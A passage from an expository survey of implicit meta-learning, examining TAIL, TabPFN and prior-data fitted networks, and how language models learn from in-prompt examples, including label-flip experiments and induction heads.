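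Improving the encoder can raise accuracy as much as improving the learning method does. When Fifty and colleagues gave CAML a larger image encoder, its accuracy at classifying aircraft from one example of each type rose from 63.3% to 81.8%.

To separate TAIL's contribution from the encoder's, Woerner and colleagues replaced ViT-H at test time with ResNet-18, a much weaker image encoder, without retraining the transformer. They report that TAIL's advantage over the explicit classifiers grew. Averaging their results shows that this is true for only one of the two classifiers:

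| Image tasks | Examples per class | Lead over ProtoHead, ViT-H | Lead over ProtoHead, ResNet-18 | Lead over linear probe, ViT-H | Lead over linear probe, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1 | 13.2 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 22.4 |
| Everyday objects | 5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Specialised | 1 | 9.9 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| Specialised | 5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 11.9 |

TAIL's lead over ProtoHead shrank in all four comparisons. Its lead over the linear probe grew because the probe did very badly with ResNet-18, as it did on music. ProtoHead is a linear classifier, so the probe could have reached the same solution from the same features. The probe's training must have produced worse weights, and better training settings might have closed much of the gap.

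TAIL still led ProtoHead by 6.8 points on specialised images with one example per class, using features it had never encountered. Meta-training therefore gave the transformer some skill that doesn't depend on a particular image encoder.

### More classes than in training

Woerner and colleagues also tested TAIL on tasks with up to 100 classes and one example of each, although its training tasks had no more than five classes. It beat all the baselines up to about 70 classes, where both explicit classifiers overtook it. A second version, meta-trained with up to 50 classes, stayed ahead throughout, so the first version probably fell behind because it was trained on a narrow range of class counts. Training GPICL or CAML with 20 or more classes would have taken too much compute.

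The random choice of label vectors makes this possible. With five classes per task and 100 dictionary entries, each entry appears in about 5% of training tasks, or 500 of every 10,000. Woerner and colleagues prove that an entry is very unlikely to appear much less often than that, and they say this lets the transformer handle more classes. But the proof covers only how often each entry gets trained. The transformer never had to tell more than five entries apart at once during training, and only the experiment shows that it can handle many more. The dictionary also limits it to 100 classes, or 256 in a larger version.

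### Whether being implicit explains the results

According to Woerner and colleagues, a written learning procedure contains assumptions about what good solutions look like. These assumptions help when there are few training tasks but hurt when new tasks are very different from the training tasks. An implicit learner can pick up whatever structure a large and varied set of tasks has in common. Mishra and colleagues made a similar argument for SNAIL in 2017, saying that a system that always adapts by gradient descent can't discover a better strategy. On small photographs with one example per class, SNAIL scored 55.7%, compared with 48.7% for MAML, though SNAIL's training and test tasks came from the same collection.

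If this explanation were right, TAIL's lead over explicit methods should grow as tasks become less like those in training. With one example per class, its average lead over ProtoHead instead shrinks, from 13.2 points on everyday objects to 9.9 on specialised images, 1.5 on music and 1.0 on reviews. The reviews have only two classes, though, which leaves less room for a lead.

The results on specialised images are also inconclusive. Woerner and colleagues flag six of the nine collections because some of their classes may overlap in meaning with training classes. On the other three, which are all medical, TAIL with one example per class is 0.2 points behind ProtoHead on chest X-rays, 0.5 ahead on retinal scans and 25 ahead on blood cells. The blood-cell result is the best evidence that TAIL has an advantage on unfamiliar classes, although its training included other medical images from the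 same source.

The comparison is also uneven because the four implicit systems were meta-trained and the two explicit ones were not. Any lead for TAIL could therefore come from the meta-training rather than from the lack of a written procedure. Fifty and colleagues had compared CAML with explicit systems that were also meta-trained, and CAML beat them on most collections. But on aircraft with one example per class, CAML scored 63.3%, while MetaQDA, an explicit system that meta-trains a classical statistical classifier, scored 63.6%. On chest X-rays with five examples, the explicit systems scored between 23.0% and 27.4% and the implicit ones between 20.0% and 22.2%.

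Fifty and colleagues' results also show that the same written procedure can generalise well or badly depending on what meta-training changes. When they let meta-training adjust the encoder of a prototypical network, one-example accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.1% on ImageNet photographs but fell from 62.4% to 37.9% on aircraft. The rule for comparing a query with the prototypes did not change.

The four implicit systems performed very differently. With five examples per class, TAIL scored below both explicit classifiers on two of the nine specialised collections, CAML on four, SNAIL on five and GPICL on six. The distinction between implicit and explicit learning can't explain these differences, because all four systems are implicit.

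Some of TAIL's own design choices do improve its accuracy. Woerner and colleagues trained an otherwise identical version in which each item could attend only to earlier items, as in GPICL and SNAIL. With five examples per class, accuracy fell from 89.62% to 70.08% on reviews and from an average of 87.58% to 70.60% on specialised images. (The image averages must come from a different mix of datasets than the main results, where TAIL averages 75.8%, so they are useful only for comparing versions.) Without the random placement of features, accuracy on reviews with one example per class fell from 84.87% to 66.69%. An unrestricted random projection, which mixes the features instead of only moving them, worked about as well as random placement.

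Random projections aren't enough, though, because GPICL also uses them and still fell to chance. Restricted attention doesn't fully explain GPICL's failure, since TAIL with restricted attention reached 70% on reviews, compared with 51% for GPICL. Woerner and colleagues also had to modify GPICL's position markers to accept support sets of different sizes, and they didn't isolate the cause of the remaining gap.

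TAIL was deliberately designed with the assumption that order and label names don't matter. This assumption is an inductive bias, although Woerner and colleagues describe implicit learners as having minimal inductive biases. Fifty and colleagues had already argued for both symmetries when they designed CAML.

### What the proofs establish

Woerner and colleagues prove that the order of the support examples does not affect TAIL's predictions. This follows because the transformer treats all positions alike and each example carries its own label.

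The proof about label names uses the random dictionary. Suppose someone swaps the names "rock" and "jazz" throughout the support set. For every assignment of label vectors under the old names, an equally likely assignment under the new names gives each clip the same vector as before. The probabilities of the two answers therefore swap, and those of any other answers stay the same. The proof covers only probabilities, so two individual runs may still disagree if they draw different vectors.

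By the same argument, reordering the numbers in an encoder's output doesn't change the distribution of predictions. None of these three results depends on the values of the transformer's weights, so they also hold for a TAIL with random weights, which predicts no better than chance. The proofs rule out certain kinds of mistake, but they don't show that TAIL learns.

Woerner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that TAIL's expected risk depends only on the quality of the encoder's features and not on the kind of input. Replacing an image encoder with a text encoder changes much more than the order of the features. For example, the new features may be larger or clustered differently, and random placement corrects neither. The linear-regression transformers of Garg and colleagues did far worse when their inputs were simply three times as large. To get past this problem, Woerner and colleagues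 assert in their proof that the transformer will learn to use only relationships such as distances and angles, and that it will generalise to any encoder that keeps members of a class close together. Both claims are plausible, but they concern what training produces, so only experiments can support them.

### Practical universality

Woerner and colleagues wanted a precise replacement for terms such as "universal" and "general-purpose". Fifty and colleagues had used "universal" to describe learning new image classes without retraining. *Meta-Learning General-Purpose Learning Algorithms with Transformers*, by the same researchers as GPICL, calls a learning algorithm general-purpose if it makes predictions "across a wide range of problems" without an explicit model, loss or optimiser.

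The replacement builds on Woerner and colleagues' strict learning-curve condition, that excess risk never rises and converges to zero. A system is universally valid for a family of tasks if it meets this condition on every one of them. It is practically universal if the family also includes test tasks whose inputs or labels are of a kind that training didn't cover. The older universal consistency requires only that, for every distribution, the risk converge to the best possible value as the data grow without limit. Woerner and colleagues consider this insufficient for learning from a few examples, because it doesn't constrain performance on small support sets.

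They say that TAIL satisfies their formal properties, but they haven't shown that it is practically universal. The definition of practical universality covers the whole learning curve, but the experiments report accuracy at only two points, one and five examples per class. TAIL improved between those points on every dataset, but so did ProtoHead and the linear probe.

The frozen encoders may make convergence impossible on some tasks, because excess risk is measured against the best predictor that could use the original inputs. If an encoder gives the same features to a healthy X-ray and a diseased one, the transformer cannot tell them apart, however many labelled examples it receives. So whether TAIL meets the definition depends partly on encoders that other people trained for other purposes, and the proofs assume that those encoders are good enough.

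Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a guarantee closer to the kind the definition calls for. They split a meta-trained model's risk into the part that comes from unavoidable uncertainty about the task and the part from falling short of the Bayes-optimal predictor, then bound the second part in terms of the number and length of the training sequences. But their bound is for a simplified transformer that gives every item equal attention.

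*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that networks like TAIL converge for larger support sets. It reports that models which learn from examples in their input can underfit when there are many examples, and that the degree of underfitting depends heavily on the architecture. It also reports that ordinary training of the weights does better on difficult tasks with plenty of data.

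## TabPFN: a predictor for tables trained on invented data

TabPFN predicts the missing values in one column of a table. For example, given the records of patients with a known diagnosis, it predicts other patients' diagnoses from their age, blood pressure and other measurements. The labelled rows are the support set, and each unlabelled row is a query. TAIL's training tasks came from real images, but TabPFN's designers wrote a program that invents tables, then trained a transformer to predict hidden labels in about 100 million of them. Because the program can produce a new table every time, the network can't do well by memorising a fixed list of tasks.

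### Why the loss leads to Bayesian prediction

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general method and called the resulting systems prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over possible tasks before any data arrive. A PFN's prior is a program that generates data sets at random, and the designers don't need a formula for the distribution.

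At each training step, the program draws a task and uses it to generate a support set S and a query x with label y. The network takes S and x as input and assigns each possible label a probability q(y | x, S). Its loss is −log q(y | x, S) for the true label y.

As with Ortega and colleagues' coins, data sets with the same S and x come from different tasks, so the query's label varies among them. Let p(y | x, S) be the proportion with label y, which is also the probability that Bayes' rule gives to y under this prior. The average loss over these data sets is the cross-entropy between p and q, which splits into two parts:

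−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The sums run over the possible labels. The first part is the uncertainty that would remain with perfect predictions, and the network can't change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So if the network is flexible enough to represent p, it reaches the lowest loss only by making the Bayes-optimal prediction for every support set and query the program can generate.

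For the coins, the best prediction after h heads in n tosses was (h + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 4/6 after heads, heads, heads, tails. Counting generated sequences gives the same number. A coin whose chance of heads is r produces these four tosses with probability r³(1 − r), which averages 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20 if r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The same sequence followed by another head has average probability 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30. Out of 60,000 generated sequences, about 3,000 begin this way and about 2,000 of those continue with heads, so the network should predict heads with probability 2,000/3,000, or 4/6.

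A network that predicted 3/4, the observed share of heads, would have an average loss of 0.654 instead of 0.637. The difference of 0.017 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The best prediction depends on the program. If it draws coins with r near 1/2 more often, with density 6r(1 − r), the best prediction after the same four tosses is 5/8. If it never draws a coin with r above 1/2, the best prediction stays at or below 1/2 however many heads come up.

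With coins, the network sees the same opening sequence thousands of times. Two random tables of decimal numbers are almost never identical, so the network sees each table only once, with a few labels, and has to apply what it learned from similar tables.

### Checking the approximation

Müller and colleagues first tested PFNs on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. Under these priors, the Bayes-optimal prediction has an exact formula. The trained network's predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones and got closer as the network trained on more data sets.

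When the program also varied the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how smooth its functions were, no exact formula was available. Müller and colleagues therefore compared the PFN with NUTS, a standard algorithm that draws possible explanations in proportion to their probability given the data. The PFN had a lower loss and was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster.

*Universal priors* (2026) also found only small differences between a transformer's answers and the exact Bayesian ones on simple priors, which contained two, five or ten possible distributions. But *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the Bayesian answer became harder to approximate as the inputs had more dimensions and the prior had more components.

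No such check is possible for TabPFN's much richer prior, because nobody can compute the exact answer. The training loss doesn't isolate the divergence either, because it also includes an unknown amount of unavoidable uncertainty. If one network has a lower loss than another on the same generated data, it is closer to the ideal, but the losses don't show how far either network is from it.

### How the program invents tables

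Hollmann, Müller and colleagues published the best-known version of TabPFN in *Nature*, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). To invent each data set, their program chooses a size and a level of difficulty, then builds a random causal graph, a set of quantities linked by arrows from causes to effects. To make a row, it feeds random noise into the quantities that have no causes and passes the results along the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly chosen operation, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds more noise.

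The program then picks some quantities as columns and one as the label, and leaves out the rest. Suppose A is random noise centred on zero and B is A² plus a little more noise. If B is a column and A is the label, the network has to infer a cause from its effect. When B is 4, A is probably close to 2 or −2, so a good prediction divides the probability between them. TabPFN can express this because it predicts a distribution over possible values.

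Finally, the program distorts some columns, rounds others and deletes entries, because real tables have such problems. The transformer's input marks the missing entries, but nobody wrote a rule for predicting without them. The transformer learned to do that from the invented tables, during two weeks of training on eight graphics cards.

### Comparison with boosted trees

For about twenty years, the strongest methods for tables were gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost. These methods are algorithm-explicit. They add small decision trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the errors of the trees before it.

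Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression data sets with at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. They scored classification by how well a method ranked cases of one class above the others, and regression by a measure based on squared error. They then rescaled the scores on each data set so that the best result was 1 and the worst was 0.

| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
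|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The rescaling can make small differences look large. If the original scores on a data set ranged only from 0.90 to 0.92, a gap of 0.187 in the table would be less than 0.004 before rescaling. But TabPFN won on most of the data sets, and when trained on half of the training rows, it matched CatBoost trained on all of them.

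TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds per classification data set, and its default version beat competitors tuned for four hours. The 2.8 seconds don't include the two weeks of meta-training, which only has to happen once. TabPFN ran on a graphics card while the others ran on eight processor cores, though Hollmann and colleagues report that a graphics card didn't help the others.

Once fitted to a training table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, CatBoost makes a single prediction in 0.0002 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for TabPFN. Hollmann and colleagues also expected tree methods to do better than TabPFN on larger tables and on regression problems with many abrupt jumps.

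### Newer versions and where trees still win

The size limits have since grown a great deal. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, describes a network with 220 million parameters that accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. The company reports first place on TabArena, a public benchmark from 2025, and says that a variant using extra computation on each table won 96% of comparisons there with RealMLP, the best conventional method. RealMLP is an ordinary neural network trained separately on each table.

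Competing systems trained on invented tables have also outperformed tree-based models on standard benchmarks, according to their developers. These systems include *TabICLv2* and the model in Google Research's *Introducing TabFM*.

Standard benchmarks mostly split each table into training and test rows at random. But a hospital may want predictions for patients at a new site, or for next year's patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 data sets that include such cases. Openly available table networks did well up to 100,000 rows, but tree methods and conventional neural networks still performed best on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a group absent from training.

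That benchmark came out before TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs reports that the new version leads the benchmark overall, but that tuned conventional neural networks are still ahead on grouped data, large tables and predictions about later periods. The conditions for the comparison on grouped data weren't entirely equal, because Prior Labs gave TabPFN each row's group on some data sets and departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. The benchmarks also aren't fully independent of TabPFN, because Lennart Purucker and Frank Hutter co-wrote the *Nature* paper as well as TabArena and *Beyond IID*.

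Medical comparisons are less favourable to TabPFN. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost clearly beat TabPFN-3, the previous version, on two collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 had higher average scores on several other medical data sets, though some leads were within the margin of error. Another paper is titled *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

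### When more rows stop helping

The first version of TabPFN trained on tables of up to 1,023 rows, yet its predictions kept improving on larger ones. The derivation can't explain this, because it covers only the table sizes in training. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains it by treating the trained network as an ordinary statistical predictor with many settings, which meta-training has tuned in advance.

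He divided the network's error into two parts. Variance comes from which rows happen to be in the table. Bias is the gap between the true probability and the network's average prediction over many such tables.

The variance of the predictions shrinks if each row's influence shrinks fast enough as the table grows. Attention ensures that it does, because each row's share of the attention gets smaller as rows are added. Nagler proved that for a one-layer transformer with bounded inputs, the variance goes to zero whatever the weights are. Even an untrained transformer's predictions would therefore stabilize with enough data, though probably at the wrong values.

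Bias is harder to remove. Suppose the true chance of label 1 is x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule averages the labels of all examples within a window of 0.3 on either side of the query. At x = 0.5 the true chance is 0.25, but the rule's prediction approaches 0.28 as the number of examples grows. A window of 0.1 would bring that limit to about 0.253 but leave fewer examples to average. Meta-training can choose the best window for the table sizes it covers, but the window is fixed afterwards, so adding examples does not remove the bias.

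Nagler proved that a predictor whose bias disappears on a wide enough range of tasks must become local, which means that distant rows eventually stop affecting its prediction as the table grows. Softmax attention doesn't do this. A row whose score is 3 lower than another's always gets e⁻³, or about 5%, of the other's weight. A growing table gains distant rows as well as nearby ones, so the distant rows keep roughly the same total share of the weight.

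To test the theory, Nagler ran the trained TabPFN on simulated tables with five columns. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of rows, as predicted. The bias fell until about 1,000 rows, roughly the size of the largest training tables, and then levelled off above zero. When he gave the network only the rows nearest to each query (22 out of 1,000, or 60 out of 10,000), the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

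These results are for the first version of TabPFN, and later systems may behave differently. TabPFN-3.5 accepts far larger tables, and *TabICLv2* uses a modified softmax intended to help it generalise to tables larger than those it was trained on.

The exact Bayesian prediction can also stop improving before it reaches the truth. Nagler showed that, under suitable conditions, it converges to the distribution closest to the true one among those the prior allows. If the program never draws a coin whose probability of heads is above 1/2, the prediction for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time converges to 1/2, and so would the prediction of a perfect PFN.

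### What the designers left unspecified

The designers of TabPFN specified more than those of most implicit systems. They wrote the prior, which together with Bayes' rule determines the ideal prediction for every table the prior can generate. They didn't specify how to compute that prediction, just as a request for an alphabetical list doesn't specify how to sort it. NUTS and a PFN can both approximate the ideal prediction for the same prior, but people wrote NUTS step by step, while training produced the PFN's procedure. Hollmann and colleagues accordingly call TabPFN "a learning algorithm that is itself learned".

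The designers can still change that procedure indirectly. To improve predictions on grouped data, Prior Labs changed the program so that some invented tables have test rows from a different group than the training rows. Nobody had to work out how a predictor should allow for the difference.

Some parts of the system are hand-coded, though. TabPFN-3.5 standardises the columns, averages eight predictions made from rearranged copies of the table, and classifies by taking an attention-weighted vote over the training labels. This vote has the same form as the soft nearest-neighbour rule in matching networks.

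Little is known about the computation before the vote. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* includes a variant of TabPFN-3 labelled "Half (12/24)", apparently because it uses only 12 of the network's 24 layers. On all eight medical data sets, it scored within 0.003 of the full network. If so, the procedure needs fewer steps on these tables than the architecture allows, but we can't tell from the scores what those steps are.

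## Language models that learn from examples in the prompt

The engineers who built the first large language models trained networks to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Unlike TabPFN's designers, they had no program for generating training tasks, yet the trained networks did better at many tasks when the prompt contained examples. Nobody can list all the tasks that appeared in the training text, so it's hard to tell whether a network learns something new from the examples or only uses them to identify a task it already learned.

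### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested it with only a description of a task, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its 2,048-token input, usually 10 to 100. The weights stayed the same throughout.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
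|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The trivia score of 71.2% was the best at the time for a system that couldn't look anything up, including systems whose weights had been fine-tuned (trained further) on a particular task. College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies.

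The trivia examples could at most show GPT-3 what kind of answer to give, not the answers to other questions. Brown and colleagues therefore added artificial tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text, such as unscrambling words. With 100 examples, GPT-3 restored 38.6% of words whose letters had been rotated (as in "georan" for "orange") and 15.1% of words in which only the first and last letters were still in place, but it did not learn to reverse words. With one example, its accuracy on the unscrambling tasks fell by at least half, and with none it could rarely do them.

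Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 learns such tasks from the prompt, though they couldn't confirm that the training text contained no similar puzzles. They described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from scratch. They placed translation near the recognition end, since nobody could learn French from a few dozen sentences, and word scrambling near the learning end.

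### Why text might train this ability

Ordinary training on labelled images doesn't usually produce in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of text that lead to it. They added these properties one at a time to a much simpler data set made from 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets.

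Each training sequence had eight labelled images of characters and a query. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could do the task by storing the labels in its weights. But some sequences were "bursty", meaning the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples. In those, the network could copy the label from the context. A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the most common label wouldn't work.

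Words in natural text are bursty too. An unusual surname may occur ten times in one news article and then not again for a million pages. Training provides few chances to store information about the name in the weights, but the article contains a lot of it.

To test for in-context learning, Chan and colleagues gave the trained transformer four images each of two new characters, with labels assigned at random, and asked it to label a ninth image. To test what the weights had stored, they asked for the label of a training character that didn't appear in the context. Training on a higher proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened recall of stored labels. So did increasing the number of training characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can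 have several meanings, and when the drawings of each character varied more.

Language models are good at both remembering facts and using the prompt. In most of the experiments, the networks couldn't do both well. They did when the character frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages are close to this. The network stored the common characters in its weights and used the context for others.

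These experiments used small transformers and images, so they show that such properties can produce in-context learning, but only suggest that they did so in GPT-3. They also show how meta-training can happen without anyone planning it. A bursty sequence works like a small task with its own support set, and the people who wrote the text determined how many such sequences it contained without intending to create training tasks.

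### Inferring what kind of document this is

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different reason why predicting text might lead to in-context learning. Documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a network can predict the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden property of a document a concept.

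Now suppose the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On Xie and colleagues' account, the examples show which concept applies, and the prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose that 1% of documents follow the name-and-nationality pattern, and that each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under this pattern as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the pattern's probability is 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. The examples select a pattern the network already has. The memorising predictor in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments has the same form, with stored weight vectors in place of patterns.

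Prompts made of examples don't look like real documents: a biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model of text, the predictions still become optimal as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more information about the concept than is obscured by the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because the inputs reveal information about the concept even without the labels.

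They tested this on artificial documents generated from five concepts. The trained networks did better when prompts contained more examples or longer ones. They failed on prompts from five new concepts, as expected if they only identify concepts from training. But five concepts is very few, and Raventós and colleagues' transformers also failed on new tasks when the list of training tasks was short, then succeeded when it contained tens of thousands. The failure here is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on a large part of the internet.

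LSTMs did better than transformers on these documents, with an accuracy of 95.8% on the smallest vocabulary, against 84.7% for the best transformer. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks of the same size as the transformers didn't learn in context at all. The results may differ because the tasks require different amounts of memory. A recurrent network needs to keep very little in its state to identify one of five concepts, but to label a new character it has to store the images and their labels. The LSTM that Kirsch and colleagues trained had similar trouble with random pairs.

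Other researchers have tested whether language models are Bayesian in a stricter sense. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to help set up statistical models, reports evidence that language models violate the martingale property. A predictor has this property if its current prediction equals the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each one. After heads, tails, heads, the Bayesian predictor for coins gives heads a probability of 3/5. The next toss will change this to 4/6 if it is heads and 3/6 if it is tails, and the weighted average is again 3/5. A predictor that lacks this property on data like these tosses can't be applying Bayes' rule.

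However, the property is required only when the order of the data doesn't matter. Order does matter in Xie and colleagues' model of text, and the accuracy of their transformers varied by 10 to 40 points between orderings of the same four examples. So the violation counts against the idea that language models perform ideal statistical inference, but it doesn't rule out that they infer a concept from the examples.

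### Prompts with random labels

If the examples only identify the task, it shouldn't matter much whether their labels are correct. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3. The tests used 26 data sets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text and answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples, with either the correct labels or labels drawn at random from the task's options.

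When the examples in the prompt had random labels, accuracy (or a related score, for classification) fell by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In most cases, prompts with random labels still did much better than prompts without examples.

An algorithm that learned only from the support set would do no better than chance here. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on film reviews with random labels, for example, can't separate good reviews from bad ones. So the language models must already have learned something about which label goes with which text.

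Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the prompt to find out what the examples contribute:

- **The inputs.** When they replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, several of the models lost 3 to 16 points.
- **The set of labels.** Using random English words as labels cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. It cost almost nothing with an alternative method, which asks how probable the text is given each label.
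- **The format.** Prompts that listed only the inputs or only the labels did about as badly as prompts without examples, or worse.

MetaICL, one of the six models, had been meta-trained on labelled data sets to learn from examples in its input. It was the least sensitive to the labels, losing only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that meta-training encouraged the model to rely on whatever was easiest to use, such as the format. This fits the experiments on scrambled digits and Markov chains, in which explicit meta-training also produced networks that only identified tasks.

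Some results differ greatly from the averages. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a mild test, because in a task with two classes half of them are correct by chance. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, although MetaICL kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples. Min and colleagues also cite a later study by Kim and colleagues (2022), which found that reversing the labels substantially lowers classification performance.

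Min and colleagues point out that whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. Their results suggest that these models didn't learn new tasks in the sense of picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples. The models did learn if the term includes making better predictions by adapting to the inputs, labels and format in the prompt. The results only partly meet Kirsch and colleagues' requirement that predictions improve as the support set grows. Four examples were much better than none, but using more than eight brought little further improvement, whether the labels were right or wrong.

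### Learning labels that contradict the training text

Reversed labels can show whether a model is able to learn a new relation from the prompt, whereas random labels contain no relation to learn. If every positive review in the prompt has the label "negative" and every negative review has the label "positive", a model that only recognises the task as sentiment analysis will keep giving the usual answers, while a model that learns from the labels will reverse its answers.

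Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings of the labels. The largest models followed the swapped labels in the examples, so their accuracy, measured against the usual labels, fell below chance. It is hard to explain this by saying that the models recognized a sentiment task, since the training text overwhelmingly uses "positive" for positive things. They could still have recognized something more abstract, such as a game in which words swap meanings, which a few examples would be enough to identify.

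In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately in three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. Task recognition, their term for task identification, can work even if the labels are wrong. Task learning is the ability to pick up a relation between inputs and labels that training didn't supply. To isolate task learning, they replaced the usual labels with arbitrary symbols, so that a model could learn what each symbol meant only from the examples.

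Task recognition alone gave results well above chance, but it didn't improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning appeared only as the models got larger, and it kept improving with more examples. This difference explains much of the disagreement, because Min and colleagues kept the familiar labels and averaged over mostly small models, and under those conditions performance comes mostly from task recognition.

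In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities during training and found that they compete, and that in-context learning was worse where the competition was stronger. They then combined two small models, adapting to the strengths of each, and the pair outperformed a model with more than twice as many parameters. Park and colleagues had observed a similar competition between memorising and generalising strategies in much smaller transformers.

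In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), de Wynter ran a large set of experiments that controlled for memorised answers, prompt wording, and differences between the examples and the test cases. He concluded that in-context learning is a form of learning but generalises poorly to unseen tasks. With enough examples, the choice of model and the style of the prompt made little difference. But accuracy varied a lot between formally similar tasks, whereas a learner that had found the underlying rule should do about equally well on them.

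All these tests used models released between 2019 and 2024. Task learning grew with size in those models, so today's larger ones probably rely on it more. But most of them have also been trained extensively to follow instructions, which Wei and colleagues found made models rely more on the usual meanings of labels. The old figures are therefore a poor guide to current models.

### Induction heads and task vectors

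The behavioural tests do not show how a language model uses its examples. The best understood mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified in language models before it appeared in the Markov-chain experiments. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer.

Suppose a prompt consists of the tokens "Mira", "Voss", "left", ".", "Mira", and the surname Voss never occurred in training. At "Voss", a head in an earlier layer stores the information that the previous token was "Mira". At the second "Mira", the induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Voss" and raises the probability that "Voss" comes next.

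These steps are the same for any name. The weights contain a rule for finding and copying text that the prompt supplies. If "Mira" is treated as the input and "Voss" as its label, the rule is close to one-nearest-neighbour, except that it requires an exact match.

Most tasks require more than an exact match. In the prompt about nationalities, "Marie Curie" doesn't appear in the examples, and copying "German" or "Indian" from them would give the wrong answer. The model has to work out what the examples have in common and apply that to the new name.

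*When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later findings. Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt then compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in several language models. In larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, which may develop from induction heads during training.

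Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, measured how compact such a representation can be. They used Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model whose internal state at each position is a list of 4,096 numbers. They ran it on a clean prompt, whose examples all showed the same relation, and on a corrupted prompt, whose examples didn't. Then they copied part of the internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run.

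Copying the state along about 70 of the 4,096 directions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. For example, if corruption had lowered accuracy from 90% to 40%, this would bring it back to about 79%. Copying everything except those directions restored none of it. Inserting the state for a different relation shifted the model's predictions towards that relation.

The experiment shows that these directions can control the prediction, which is stronger evidence than a probe provides. But Tang and colleagues say they haven't recovered the whole mechanism, and they cite earlier work showing that this kind of intervention can steer a model through directions it doesn't normally use. Their relations came from a collection of facts about the world, which the model could have learned in training. Xie and colleagues' account predicts a signal that identifies which relation to look up, but a model may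 learn in some other way that an arbitrary symbol stands for a positive review.

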